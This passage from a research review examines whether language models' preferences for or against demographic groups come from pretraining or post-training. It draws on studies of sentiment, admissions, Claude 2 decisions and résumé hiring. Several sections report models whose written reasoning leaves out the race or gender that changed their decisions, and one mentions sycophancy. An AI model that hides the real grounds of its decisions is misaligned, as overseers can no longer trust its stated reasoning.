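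The preprint's results for Tulu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, isolate the effect of preference tuning. They cover each model size after SFT and again after DPO, both with the instruction prompt. DPO reduced solidarity from 1.63 to 1.04 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 1.39 to 0.92 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But in the smallest model, solidarity rose from 1.27 to 1.39 and hostility from 0.99 to 1.53. Preference tuning can therefore weaken in-group favour, but doesn't do so reliably.

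A few tuned models seem to have gone past parity. Llama 2 70B Chat had a hostility of 0.72, meaning its "They are" sentences were less likely to be negative than its "We are" sentences. OpenChat 3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 after DPO had similar ratios. None of the three results comes near the study's significance threshold, which is strict to allow for its many tests, so they are at most weak evidence of overcorrection.

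GPT-4's near-parity on the instruction prompt may not carry over to ordinary use. In a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the chatbot's own sentences had a solidarity of 1.71 and a hostility of 1.40. Hu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may contribute to this. Another likely reason is that people ask chatbots to draft advertisements and business letters, in which "we" refers to the user's company.

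### Who "we" are

A language model has no nationality, race or sex, so its "in-group" can only be the group of the people who wrote its training text or of the speaker it is imitating. These groups are usually the same in web text, but a prompt can make them differ. For example, a model trained mostly on American writing can still produce a speech by a French patriot.

In the partisan experiment, the group a model favoured depended on whose tweets it was trained on. GPT-2 completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican tweets, and with "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic tweets. Both versions started from the same base model, and both produced more hostile text about "them" after training. Averaging the two results would give a high measure of hostility even though the hostility was directed at different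 groups.

Hu and colleagues' preprint also includes a small experiment with named groups. The team prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with phrases such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and with matching phrases for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The ratios were similar to those for the phrases without a named group. But both prompts in a pair are about the same group, so the experiment compares women described as "we" with women described as "they", not women with men. A model could have high solidarity for both women and men while valuing one well above the other.

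Some of this favour may reflect how organisations introduce themselves rather than group loyalty. Companies, clubs and charities use "We are" in their introductions and rarely describe themselves negatively. One GPT-2 completion in the study, for example, describes "a group of talented young people". The team sorted sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and controlled for topic. Solidarity remained in 44 models and hostility in 37, so topic is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, this doesn't control for a text's purpose, since an advertisement for a hotel and a complaint about it share a topic.

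The study supports the general premise that models learn group attitudes from text, but it can't show which person a base model would choose if asked to save an American or a Nigerian, or to hire a man or a woman. Prompts for those choices usually describe both groups in the third person and may not indicate which group, if either, the speaker belongs to.

### Groups in Llama 2's training text

Touvron and colleagues counted how many documents in the English part of Llama 2's pretraining corpus mentioned each of several named groups. Among documents with a third-person pronoun such as "she", "he" or "they", 50.73% had a "he" form and 28.45% a "she" form. But among documents with a word for gender or sex, "female" appeared in 50.0% and "male" in 39.1%. Writers often mention a woman's sex and leave a man's unstated, so a group can appear less often in a corpus and still be labelled more often.

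The corpus also leaned towards the West. "American" appeared in 69.4% of the documents that named a nationality, compared with 16.5% for "Indian", the next most common. "European" was the most frequent term for race or ethnicity, and "Christian" the most frequent for religion. Touvron and colleagues left "white" and "black" out of the published ranking because both words often refer only to colour, so the ranking doesn't show how often web writers mention white people.

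These counts don't show whether a group is mentioned favourably. The five most common terms for sexual orientation all concerned LGBTQ people, but the documents containing them could be sympathetic, hostile or neutral. GPT-4o was trained on a different corpus, but if that corpus also mentioned Americans most often, frequent mention didn't prevent the model from ranking them last.

Touvron and colleagues then measured how the models wrote about groups. They gave each model the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people or beliefs, let it continue, and used a word-based program to score the sentiment from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The average scores for the largest Llama 2 were:

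| Subject of the prompt | Base, 70B | Chat, 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| African Americans | 0.34 | 0.43 | +0.09 |
| Asian Americans | 0.42 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| American actors | 0.28 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| American actresses | 0.44 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| Christianity | 0.29 | 0.52 | +0.23 |
| Islam | 0.34 | 0.50 | +0.16 |
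| Sikhism | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

European Americans already scored lowest of the four racial groups in the base model, and actresses already scored above actors. Both patterns held in all 12 pretrained models that Touvron and colleagues tested, including models from other developers. The low score for European Americans in the chat models therefore did not originate in safety training, and tuning narrowed the gap. In all four sizes of Llama 2, tuning raised scores more for European Americans than for African Americans, and more for actors than for actresses.

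The religion scores are less consistent. Tuning raised the score for Sikhism in the smallest Llama 2 model from 0.16, the lowest of the five religions, to 0.62, the highest. Sharpening can't produce this reversal, so it looks more like overcorrection. But Islam's score rose clearly more than Christianity's in only one of the four model sizes, and the scores vary so much between sizes that a single reversal is weak evidence.

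These scores are a seriously flawed measure of the model's attitudes because they cover the Wikipedia opening as well as the model's continuation. If the openings about actresses mention more awards, actresses will score higher whatever the model adds. This matters less when comparing the base and chat models, because both get the same openings. Sentiment also differs from valuation, since a model may write warmly about actresses and still choose a man for a job.

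A second test points in the opposite direction. Touvron and colleagues prompted the models with sentences about 13 minority groups, some neutral and some with implied prejudice, and measured how often the continuation was toxic. The largest base Llama 2 produced toxic continuations for 31.05% of prompts about women, 32.90% of those about Mexicans and 28.43% of those about Black people. The chat version almost never did so for any group. The test had no prompts about men or white people, so it can't show that the base model treats minorities worse than majorities. But the two tests together show that the same base model can write warmly about women after a Wikipedia opening and abusively after a different one.

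### Why inheritance predicts no single direction

Web text contains both prejudice and opposition to it, so a base model learns to predict both. Even if every writer favoured some group, the overall balance of the text would depend on which group each writer favoured and how much each one wrote.

Suppose members of group A write 70 of every 100 documents, members of group B write the other 30, and each document favours one group by the same amount. If everyone favours their own group, 70 documents favour A and 30 favour B. If 30 of A's documents favour B instead, 40 favour A and 60 favour B. The skew a model inherits from this text therefore changes direction without any post-training. You couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting how often the corpus mentions A and B.

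A language model predicts what would come next after a particular prompt, so documents that resemble the prompt influence its output more than the rest of the corpus does. A hiring prompt may lead the model to write like a personnel department, which publishes statements about equal opportunity, while an insult may lead it to write like users of a hostile forum. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* gives a related example of how much the source of a description matters. It collected descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups and found much more diverse views in language models than in the search engine Baidu's suggested completions, which come from people's queries.

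Base models can inherit a preference for a disadvantaged group. In Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, base models gave women and Black candidates small advantages. They can also inherit biases against such groups, including hidden associations that survive tuning. Post-training therefore may not be the source of a chat model's preference for minorities. A base model's prejudiced response to one prompt also doesn't establish a consistent bias against that group.

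This makes inheritance from pretraining harder to refute, because some mixture of web text could produce a skew in almost any direction. But if the skew is inherited, both models in a matched pair should still rank groups the same way, and changing the pretraining text should change that ranking. If the skew is in-group favour, it should also depend on the speaker. A base model should favour Nigerians more when completing a Nigerian doctor's decision than when completing an American doctor's.

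Post-training could also produce a skew without teaching the model a new attitude to groups. A base model can imitate many speakers, and post-training makes it write almost always as one of them, a polite and careful assistant. If writers of that kind favour disadvantaged groups in web text, the tuned model will too. Comparing the base and tuned models would then show a skew that appeared in post-training, even though the model learned the attitude in pretraining. Researchers could check this by having the base model complete a dialogue in which such an assistant makes the choice. If the skew appears there but not on a plain prompt, post-training probably only had to select an attitude the model already had.

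## Law school admissions at rising amounts of feedback training

If post-training changes how a model treats groups, more of it should produce a larger change. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), the largest Anthropic model tested went from penalising Black applicants to favouring them as RLHF continued, but only when the prompt asked it to be fair. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied the amount of feedback training while keeping the feedback data the same.

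### The same student, Black and white

Ganguli and colleagues started from a survey of about 27,000 students at 163 US law schools, which the Law School Admission Council ran between 1991 and 1997. It lists each student's race, sex, undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Researchers normally use these records to predict first-year grades, but the team used them to write questions about admission to a course. In their prompt, a law professor with limited places in a popular first-year class gives one student's race, sex, test score and grades, and asks whether to admit the student. All the students surveyed had already got into law school.

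To get a clean probability, the team wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves, up to the point where "yes" or "no" comes next. They did this twice for each student, once with the word "Black" and once with "white", and averaged the difference:

gap = average of [P(yes | Black) − P(yes | white)]

A gap of zero is parity, and a negative gap means that the model penalises Black students.

The prompt came in three versions. The first had only the question. The second added that the professor wants decisions to be "in no way biased against students based on their race or gender" and asked for a fair recommendation that isn't based on either. The third kept these additions and had the model write out how to answer fairly before it answered.

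The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained each size once with RLHF to be a helpful dialogue model. They tested each one after 50 training steps, after 100, and then every 100 steps up to 1,000.

### From a penalty to a preference

For the 175-billion-parameter model, the gaps in percentage points were roughly:

| Prompt | At 50 steps | Reached parity | Later in training |
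|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −15 | Never | −3 at 800 steps |
| With the fairness instruction | −15 | Near 600 steps | +10 at 1,000 steps |
| With the instruction and reasoning | −5 | Near 200 steps | +7 at 800 steps |

At 50 steps, the instruction alone made almost no difference. By 1,000 steps, the gap under that instruction had moved by 25 points and changed sign, which sharpening can't cause. The overcorrection explanation predicts this change from a penalty to a preference, and Ganguli and colleagues write that larger models can "over-correct".

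The shrinking gap without the instruction is weaker evidence, because a gap in probabilities also shrinks when a model admits nearly everyone. Suppose a model admits 50% of Black students and 65% of white students. If training raised those rates to 93% and 96%, the gap would fall from 15 points to 3, but the difference in log-odds would stay at about 0.6. Ganguli and colleagues report the gaps but not the admission rates behind them, so the smaller gap may reflect less prejudice or only a higher overall admission rate.

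The results also depended on model size. At 800 steps, models below 52 billion parameters were close to parity with or without the instruction, perhaps because the student's race barely affected their answers. The 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students without the instruction, and about 5 points more likely with it. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) found that newer models with as few as 3.8 billion parameters could reduce their bias when told to, so the size threshold applies only to the models of the time.

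The series starts at 50 steps of feedback training, so it doesn't include a true base model. Fifty steps is a small part of the run, so the base model may well have penalised Black students too, but Ganguli and colleagues didn't measure it. We also can't assume that other base models behave the same way, because those in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment gave Black candidates a small advantage. Ganguli and colleagues also had only one training run for each model size, compared only two races, and didn't systematically vary the wording of the prompts.

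They take no position on whether favouring Black students is better or worse than parity. They say this depends on context and local laws, and that some people may consider positive discrimination morally justified.

### What the model took fairness to mean

A model that fully followed the instruction not to base its recommendation on race would have a gap of zero. After 1,000 steps of RLHF, the gap had instead reversed to 10 points in favor of Black students. RLHF may have taught the model to prefer Black students, and the instruction only brought out that preference. Or RLHF may have taught it to give instructions more weight, while pretraining had taught it that fairness includes making up for past disadvantage.

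Ganguli and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second possibility. They argue that large models learn both to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as discrimination, and they point out that human text contains examples of both prejudice and people correcting it. They never defined bias for the model. If they are right, post-training taught the model to follow instructions, but much of the direction of the change came from web text, so the sign change would be partly inherited from pretraining.

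The results don't settle whether the model had a standing preference for Black students or was following the instruction to be fair. It never favoured them without the instruction, which suggests it was following the instruction. But even without it, the penalty against Black students shrank with more feedback training, and obedience would be hard to credit for that unless greater leniency explains the change. The wording may also have contributed, because a model could associate a request not to be "biased against" students with the students who usually face bias.

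Models can act on different ideas of fairness. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested prompts that asked for the fairest answer but added that treating groups fairly doesn't mean treating them the same. These prompts moved models towards treating groups differently on questions about values, but had little effect on questions of fact.

A preference that at first appears only under an instruction could also become permanent. To avoid repeating the instruction in every prompt, Ganguli and colleagues suggest collecting the answers a model gives under it, then fine-tuning the model on the plain questions paired with those answers. They compare this to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model checks its own answers against written principles and then trains on the results. They didn't try this in the experiment, but if a developer did it with the law school answers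 from the end of the run, the model would learn to favour Black students even when nobody mentioned fairness.

### Claude 2's decisions about people

In December 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader test of a finished product, Claude 2, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used 70 short scenarios written by a language model. Each asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the answer the person would want. The team filled in every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, making 135 versions of each scenario, and measured how much each attribute changed the log-odds of "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man.

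Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people, even without any instruction to be fair. So by then at least one Anthropic model had by default the kind of preference that the law school model showed only when instructed. The study had no base version of Claude 2 for comparison, so it can't show whether this preference came from pretraining or post-training.

The age result fits what Ganguli and colleagues found in a separate test, where their models relied less on stereotypes about race, gender identity and sexual orientation than on those about age, disability and several other categories. They speculated that the people who wrote hostile prompts for the feedback data had concentrated on race, gender and sexuality. If so, post-training would strongly affect how models treat race and sex but leave prejudice against older people mostly unchanged, and a model could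 favour Black applicants and women while still penalising a 90-year-old.

Fairness instructions affected Claude 2 differently. When the prompt said that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, or warned that discrimination is illegal, the skews shrank sharply, including those in favour of women and non-white people. The same kind of instruction had moved the law school model past parity. Such instructions may counteract whichever skew a model already has, and sometimes overcorrect it.

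### Later models, with and without instructions

Later tests mostly find the same favour for women and Black people, but they suggest that instructions not to discriminate are much less dependable than they had seemed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of the Claude 2 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, and wrote a blinded version of each with race and gender removed. Both models favoured Black people, and still did when told not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them.

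The instructions did reduce some of the skew. But they also moved the models' answers further from the ones the models gave when they really didn't know. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answers, in log-odds:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

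If a model had simply stopped using race and gender, its preference between groups would have moved towards zero. In some scenarios, the preference reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. Qwen favoured women in the same scenario by default, and men when told not to discriminate. These are single cases, but they suggest that an instruction can overshoot in either direction, whereas a fixed idea that fairness means helping the disadvantaged would lead a model to overshoot in only one.

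In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring prompts that always included an instruction against bias. In simple prompts, the instruction kept racial gaps close to zero. When the prompts also gave the name, location and culture of a real company, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash became 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to interview Black candidates than otherwise identical white candidates. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps stayed at a similar size when the company's statements about diversity were removed, so those statements alone don't explain them.

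Reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The team examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their stated reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and every unstated race or gender bias they detected favoured minorities or women. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on how the résumé indicated gender, and candidates with Black-sounding names by 3.0 to 3.7 points. They suggest overcorrection during RLHF as a possible cause but didn't test it, which would require matched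 pairs of models with and without RLHF.

Models from outside Anthropic have also favoured younger people. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured younger people, women and African Americans in both English and Dutch when the prompt stated these characteristics.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) question whether such differences are about demographics, since any edit can change a model's answer. On a set of medical questions, changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. They then ran the Claude 2 scenarios on Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter model seemed to repeat Claude 2's pattern. The log-odds of "yes" were 1.00 higher for a 60-year-old Black man, and 0.72 lower for a 100-year-old white man, than for a 60-year-old white man. An increase of 1.00 would raise a 50% chance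 to 73%. But none of the 14 differences they tested, on either of two model sizes, was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase of similar length.

This caution applies to both Anthropic studies, which lacked such a control. However, the tests Yang and colleagues used on these scenarios measure how much answers change, not whether they change in a consistent direction. A paraphrase may raise the chance of "yes" in one scenario and lower it in the next, whereas stating that the applicant is Black raised it on average. All four non-white groups had higher scores than the white man of 60. His prompt could have happened to produce an unusually low score, but white men aged 20 to 50 scored almost the same. Llama 3.1 therefore probably does favour non-white people, though in a typical decision the effect is no larger than that of rewording the prompt.

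Some tuned models still favor white applicants. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that the small tuned model Gemma 2B admitted 26% more white than Black applicants in a hypothetical admissions task, and that none of their fairness prompts fixed this. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the direction of the bias depended on the wording of the job advertisement. With inclusive language, most models scored non-white candidates higher than white ones, by up to 2.03 points. With language associated with exclusion, such as an emphasis on cultural fit, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower.

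## Hiring decisions by ten matched pairs of base and tuned models

Wang and colleagues gave ten matched pairs of base and tuned models the same choices between job candidates. Post-training made the models respond roughly four times as strongly to qualifications, and their preferences for women and Black candidates grew by only a somewhat larger factor. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues drew, which was that post-training, which they call alignment, is the main driver of the models' unequal treatment of groups.

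### Choosing between two résumés

The experiment covers 29 models, 20 tuned and nine base, and 177 occupations that make up nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the team took the usual education, experience and skills from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, and drew 100 candidate profiles at random. GPT-4o described each candidate's past jobs, under instructions to avoid names, pronouns and any hint of the candidate's group.

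The team then made eight copies of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not disabled. The copies differ only in a short block at the top, which states these attributes next to a declaration of the right to work.

Each prompt gave a model the job's requirements and two résumés, and asked it to answer "1" or "2". Each model saw 400 pairs per occupation and made 70,800 choices in total. The two résumés always came from different profiles, so the candidates differed in qualifications and often in group. The same choices therefore show how much a year of education and a candidate's sex each affected a model's decisions.

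The team analysed the choices with a logit regression:

log[P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁ΔFemale + β₂ΔBlack + β₃ΔDisabled + δ·Δqualifications + λ·Δposition

Each Δ is candidate i's value minus candidate j's. A coefficient of 0.1186 for "female" means that, all else being equal, being a woman multiplies the odds of selection by e^0.1186, or about 1.13.

The ten pairs include only nine base models because one Qwen3 base model has two tuned versions, one of them a reasoning model. Most of the pairs come from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 have no public base versions, so they appear only among the tuned models. At least one pair is loosely matched, since the paper compares the tuned Llama 3.3 70B with the base version of Llama 3 70B, an earlier release that may have had different pretraining.

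### The reported effects

Across all 20 tuned models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for men, 8% higher for Black than for white candidates, and 6% lower for disabled than for non-disabled candidates. These effects are modest. If two candidates differed only in sex, an average tuned model would pick the woman about 53% of the time. The effects roughly add up, so it would pick a Black woman over an equally qualified white man about 55% of the time.

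The preference for women was also the most consistent across models. In an earlier version of the paper, all 19 tuned models favoured women and 17 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others penalised them.

The base models favored and penalized the same groups, but much less strongly. Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. An increase of 396% means the tuned coefficient is almost five times the base one.

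These percentages are unstable because the base coefficients are close to zero. The earlier version of the paper had nine pairs instead of ten, and its figures were 325%, 330% and 171%. Between the two versions, the tuned models' coefficient for women barely changed, from 0.123 to 0.126. The reported amplification rose mostly because the base coefficient fell from 0.0290 to 0.0255.

### Comparison with human employers

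Wang and colleagues also say that language models reverse the racial discrimination that Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert's meta-analysis found among employers. The meta-analysis gives a callback ratio of 0.68, and other studies of employers found smaller gaps in the same direction. Quillian and colleagues' review of 28 US field experiments implies that Black applicants get about 0.74 times as many callbacks as white applicants. Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, and their results imply a ratio of about 0.87. For disability, Ameri and colleagues found that employers expressed interest in disabled applicants 26% less often, compared with 41% in the meta-analysis.

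The base models also gave Black candidates a small advantage, so the choice of benchmark matters little for identifying the source of the skew. Whatever the cause, the models' skew already differed in direction from employers' before post-training. Post-training moved the models further from employers on race and sex.

The human and model experiments also measure different things. An employer in a field experiment sees one fictitious application among many real ones and can call back everybody or nobody, whereas the models had to choose one of two candidates. Field experiments usually signal race with a name, which can also suggest the applicant's social class, but the models were given an explicit statement of race. That statement resembles an equal-opportunity form, which a model may associate with efforts to hire more minorities. An employer who read such a statement might also behave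 differently from one who saw only the name Jamal.

### The effects in years of education

Logit coefficients mix preference with randomness, so if tuning only sharpened the models' choices, it would multiply every coefficient by the same number. The table below tests this with the base coefficients and the changes with tuning that Wang and colleagues report for the ten pairs. The last two columns are not in the paper and come from adding and dividing those figures.

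| Attribute | Base | Tuned | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 |
| Skills (one standard deviation) | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.1 |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 |

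The weights on qualifications rose by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. The weights on being a woman and on being Black rose slightly more, by a factor of about 5, and the weight on disability rose less, by a factor of 2.5.

The exchange rate between sex and education, which randomness doesn't affect, is 0.0255/0.0214 in the base models, so being a woman was worth as much as 1.19 extra years of education. In the tuned models it is 0.1263/0.0967, or 1.31 years. The same calculation for the other groups and qualifications, again not in the paper, gives:

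| Unit | Female advantage, base → tuned | Black advantage, base → tuned | Disability penalty, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 1.19 → 1.31 | 0.87 → 0.99 | 1.61 → 0.90 |
| Years of work | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.37 → 0.22 |
| Standard deviations of skill | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.29 |
| Standard deviations of grades | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.18 |

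Measured as an equivalent amount of education, the advantage of women rose by 10%, compared with the reported 396%. Measured as an equivalent difference in grades, it rose by about 42%. The advantage of Black candidates rose by 14% and 47% on the same two measures. Much of the reported amplification is therefore what we would expect if the base models already favored the same groups and post-training mostly made the models better at using résumés.

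Post-training weakened the disability penalty relative to every qualification in the regression, which reverses the conclusion about disability. To have an even chance against a non-disabled rival, a disabled candidate needs about 1.6 more years of education with the base models, but only 0.9 with the tuned ones. A disabled candidate whose qualifications only equal the rival's still does slightly worse after post-training, because the tuned models would pick that candidate about 48% of the time, compared with about 49% for the base models. The reported increase is therefore a real difference in outcomes, but it isn't evidence that post-training taught the models to value disabled people less.

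The base models chose so erratically that the regression predicts their choices no better than a coin toss would (a pseudo R² of −0.003, against 0.289 for the tuned models). But erratic choices don't by themselves distort the exchange rate. If a base model ignored the résumés three times out of four and judged them exactly as its tuned version does the fourth time, every small coefficient would shrink to roughly a quarter of its size in the tuned model, and the ratios between coefficients would barely change.

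### How uncertain the comparison is

The ratios for the base models are rough because each divides one small number by another. If we treat the sampling errors of the two coefficients as independent, the advantage of women in the base models could be from about 0.7 to 1.7 years of education. The change from 1.19 to 1.31 is well within that range. On the same assumption, the increase measured in grades is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, so post-training may have strengthened the preference for women somewhat. The fall in the disability penalty is also just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, whether measured in education or in grades.

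The standard errors understate the uncertainty because they account for variation between occupations but not between models, and there are only nine base models. Pooling these models could also hide opposite preferences among them.

The base models' preference for Black candidates is particularly sensitive to the method of analysis. Wang and colleagues reran the analysis with two machine-learning methods that don't assume each attribute has a simple additive effect. The coefficient of 0.019 fell to 0.010 with one and 0.004 with the other, and neither was significant at the 5% level. If the true value is zero, the base models had no preference for Black candidates, and the tuned models' preference arose in post-training. The base models' preference for women and their penalty for disabled candidates remained clearly significant with both methods.

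The result also depends on which tuned models we include. Adding the ten tuned models that have no base version in the experiment lowers women's advantage from 1.31 to 0.97 years of education, because those models give education more weight.

Base and tuned models may also respond to education for different reasons. A base model might respond to a degree because the phrase is familiar, while a tuned model might compare the degree with the job's requirements. Work experience poses a similar problem because candidates with longer careers have longer résumés, and a base model could be favouring the longer text. Such effects would make the denominator a poor measure of how much weight the base model gives to the qualifications themselves. Agreement between the ratios for several qualifications is therefore more convincing than any single ratio.

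### Women's advantage in male-dominated jobs

Sharpening can't easily explain one change that doesn't show up in averages across occupations. Wang and colleagues also estimated how each effect varied with an occupation's pay, its total employment and the share of its workers who belong to the group. In the base models, women had a significantly larger advantage in occupations where they make up a larger share of workers. This looks like an ordinary stereotype learned from text. Sharpening should have made it several times stronger, along with everything else, but the coefficient was slightly smaller in the tuned models.

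The paper's coefficients give the following advantages for women at each end of the scale, for an occupation with average pay and employment. The paper again does not include the conversion into years of education.

| Occupation | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of women | −0.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Highest share of women | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |

In the most male-dominated occupations, the base models were close to parity, while the tuned models clearly favoured women. In the most female-dominated occupations, women's advantage shrank relative to education after tuning. Post-training seems to have replaced a preference for women in women's jobs with a preference for women in nearly all jobs. This pattern looks more like overcorrection than the averages do, because the tuned models favoured women where the base models had little or no preference.

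These figures are the ends of a straight line fitted through 177 occupations, so they are less reliable than the averages. Given the standard error on that coefficient, the advantage base models give women in the most male-dominated job could be as high as about 0.8 years, which is still somewhat below the tuned models' 1.1 years.

By contrast, in the OLMo 3 life stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, the base model's stereotypes persisted through post-training. A model may be more likely to drop a stereotype when it compares two résumés against a stated requirement than when it has to invent a typical worker.

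The pay results are less informative. The tuned models favored women more in better-paid occupations, and tuning strengthened this pattern by a statistically significant amount. But the base models had a weak tendency in the same direction, and their estimate is so imprecise that sharpening could explain the difference.

### Rewards for skill and penalties for missing experience

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, the employer prefers one group. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses group membership to estimate how productive someone will be, especially when other information is missing. Wang and colleagues tested for statistical discrimination by checking whether the models gave the same qualifications different weight depending on the candidate's group.

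In the ten tuned models, one standard deviation of extra skill raised the log-odds of selection by 0.17 for a white, non-disabled man and by 0.28 for an otherwise similar woman. Black and disabled candidates also got more credit for skill. Women and Black candidates got slightly more credit for each year of work, but disabled candidates didn't.

Wang and colleagues point out that post-training more than doubled these extra rewards for skill. Here too, sharpening explains much of the change. Women's reward for skill was 86% higher than men's in the base models (0.067 against 0.036) and 66% higher in the tuned models. The relative premium for disabled candidates fell even more, while the premium for Black candidates rose slightly. The extra reward for women's work experience is better evidence of a new effect, since the base models had almost none, but it is only about 6% of the value of each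 year of experience.

The second test used candidates with no work experience. Their résumés have no employment section, and so none of the job descriptions that would reveal their skills. The base models treated the groups about the same whether this section was there or not. The tuned models became less favourable to all three groups when it was missing. The coefficients imply these odds of selection in the tuned models, relative to the comparison group:

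| Group | Both candidates have experience | Neither has experience |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 16% higher | 8% higher |
| Black candidates | 12% higher | 6% higher |
| Disabled candidates | 9% lower | 16% lower |

Tuned models seem to favour women and Black candidates most when there is evidence that they are good at the job, so they don't add a fixed bonus for belonging to a group. They may rate candidates higher for having succeeded despite obstacles, and apply negative assumptions about a group when they have no such evidence. The paper's data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models answered only with a number.

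Wang and colleagues suggest that the two effects may help explain why post-training raised the selection of women and Black candidates but lowered that of disabled ones. They explain very little of that difference. The earlier version of the paper estimates what each contributes at average qualifications, in log-odds:

| Group | Extra reward for qualifications | Penalty for missing experience | Total change with tuning |
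|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.099 | −0.011 | +0.094 |
| Black candidates | +0.109 | −0.011 | +0.073 |
| Disabled candidates | +0.080 | −0.013 | −0.049 |

Based on the first two columns, post-training should have raised the coefficient for disabled candidates by about 0.07, but the coefficient fell by 0.05. Something else must have counted against disabled candidates regardless of their qualifications. An obvious possibility is that post-training sharpened the base models' existing penalty, which would require no new attitude to disability.

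### OLMo 3's safety data

To look for training examples that could have caused either effect, Wang and colleagues examined OLMo 3, whose post-training data are public. They measured what share of its safety examples mention each group and what share defend it. The distinction matters because an example can mention disabled people without teaching the model to take their side.

If overcorrection explains the changes, the groups that safety examples defend most often should gain most from post-training. The order of the changes in the table above would fit this if safety examples defend women and Black people more often than disabled people. But with only three groups, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The hiring results also pool several model families, and developers other than the Allen Institute may have used quite different safety data.

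Safety examples are a small part of OLMo 3's SFT data, and examples about any one group are an even smaller part. They could still be a cause, since a few consistent examples can teach a model a lot. But the rest of the data also includes text about people, and a general habit of writing politely or supportively could shift the model's choices even without examples that defend a group.

Wang and colleagues also compared base and tuned models layer by layer. Each layer of a language model transforms the output of the one before, and the team looked at how the internal representation of the groups shifted at each layer. This comparison can locate a change inside the network and help show that tuning altered more than the final choice of "1" or "2". It can't show whether safety examples, ordinary instructions or preference data produced the change.

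The link between the safety data and the hiring decisions is so far a correlation, because the team did not remove any safety data and retrain the model. That test would provide much stronger evidence. If a skew survived without the examples defending a group, those examples could not have caused it.

*Monocultural Biases* examined intermediate versions of OLMo 3 and traced the model's growing bias against older applicants to SFT. The model also improved most at choosing applicants by their qualifications during that stage. In the life stories, too, most of the shift towards women appeared after SFT. These results suggest that the example answers used in SFT are an important source of change. But a base model also learns to follow the prompt during SFT, so it would respond more sharply to age or sex after that stage even if the examples taught no new attitude.

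### Ten other pairs, with names in place of stated race

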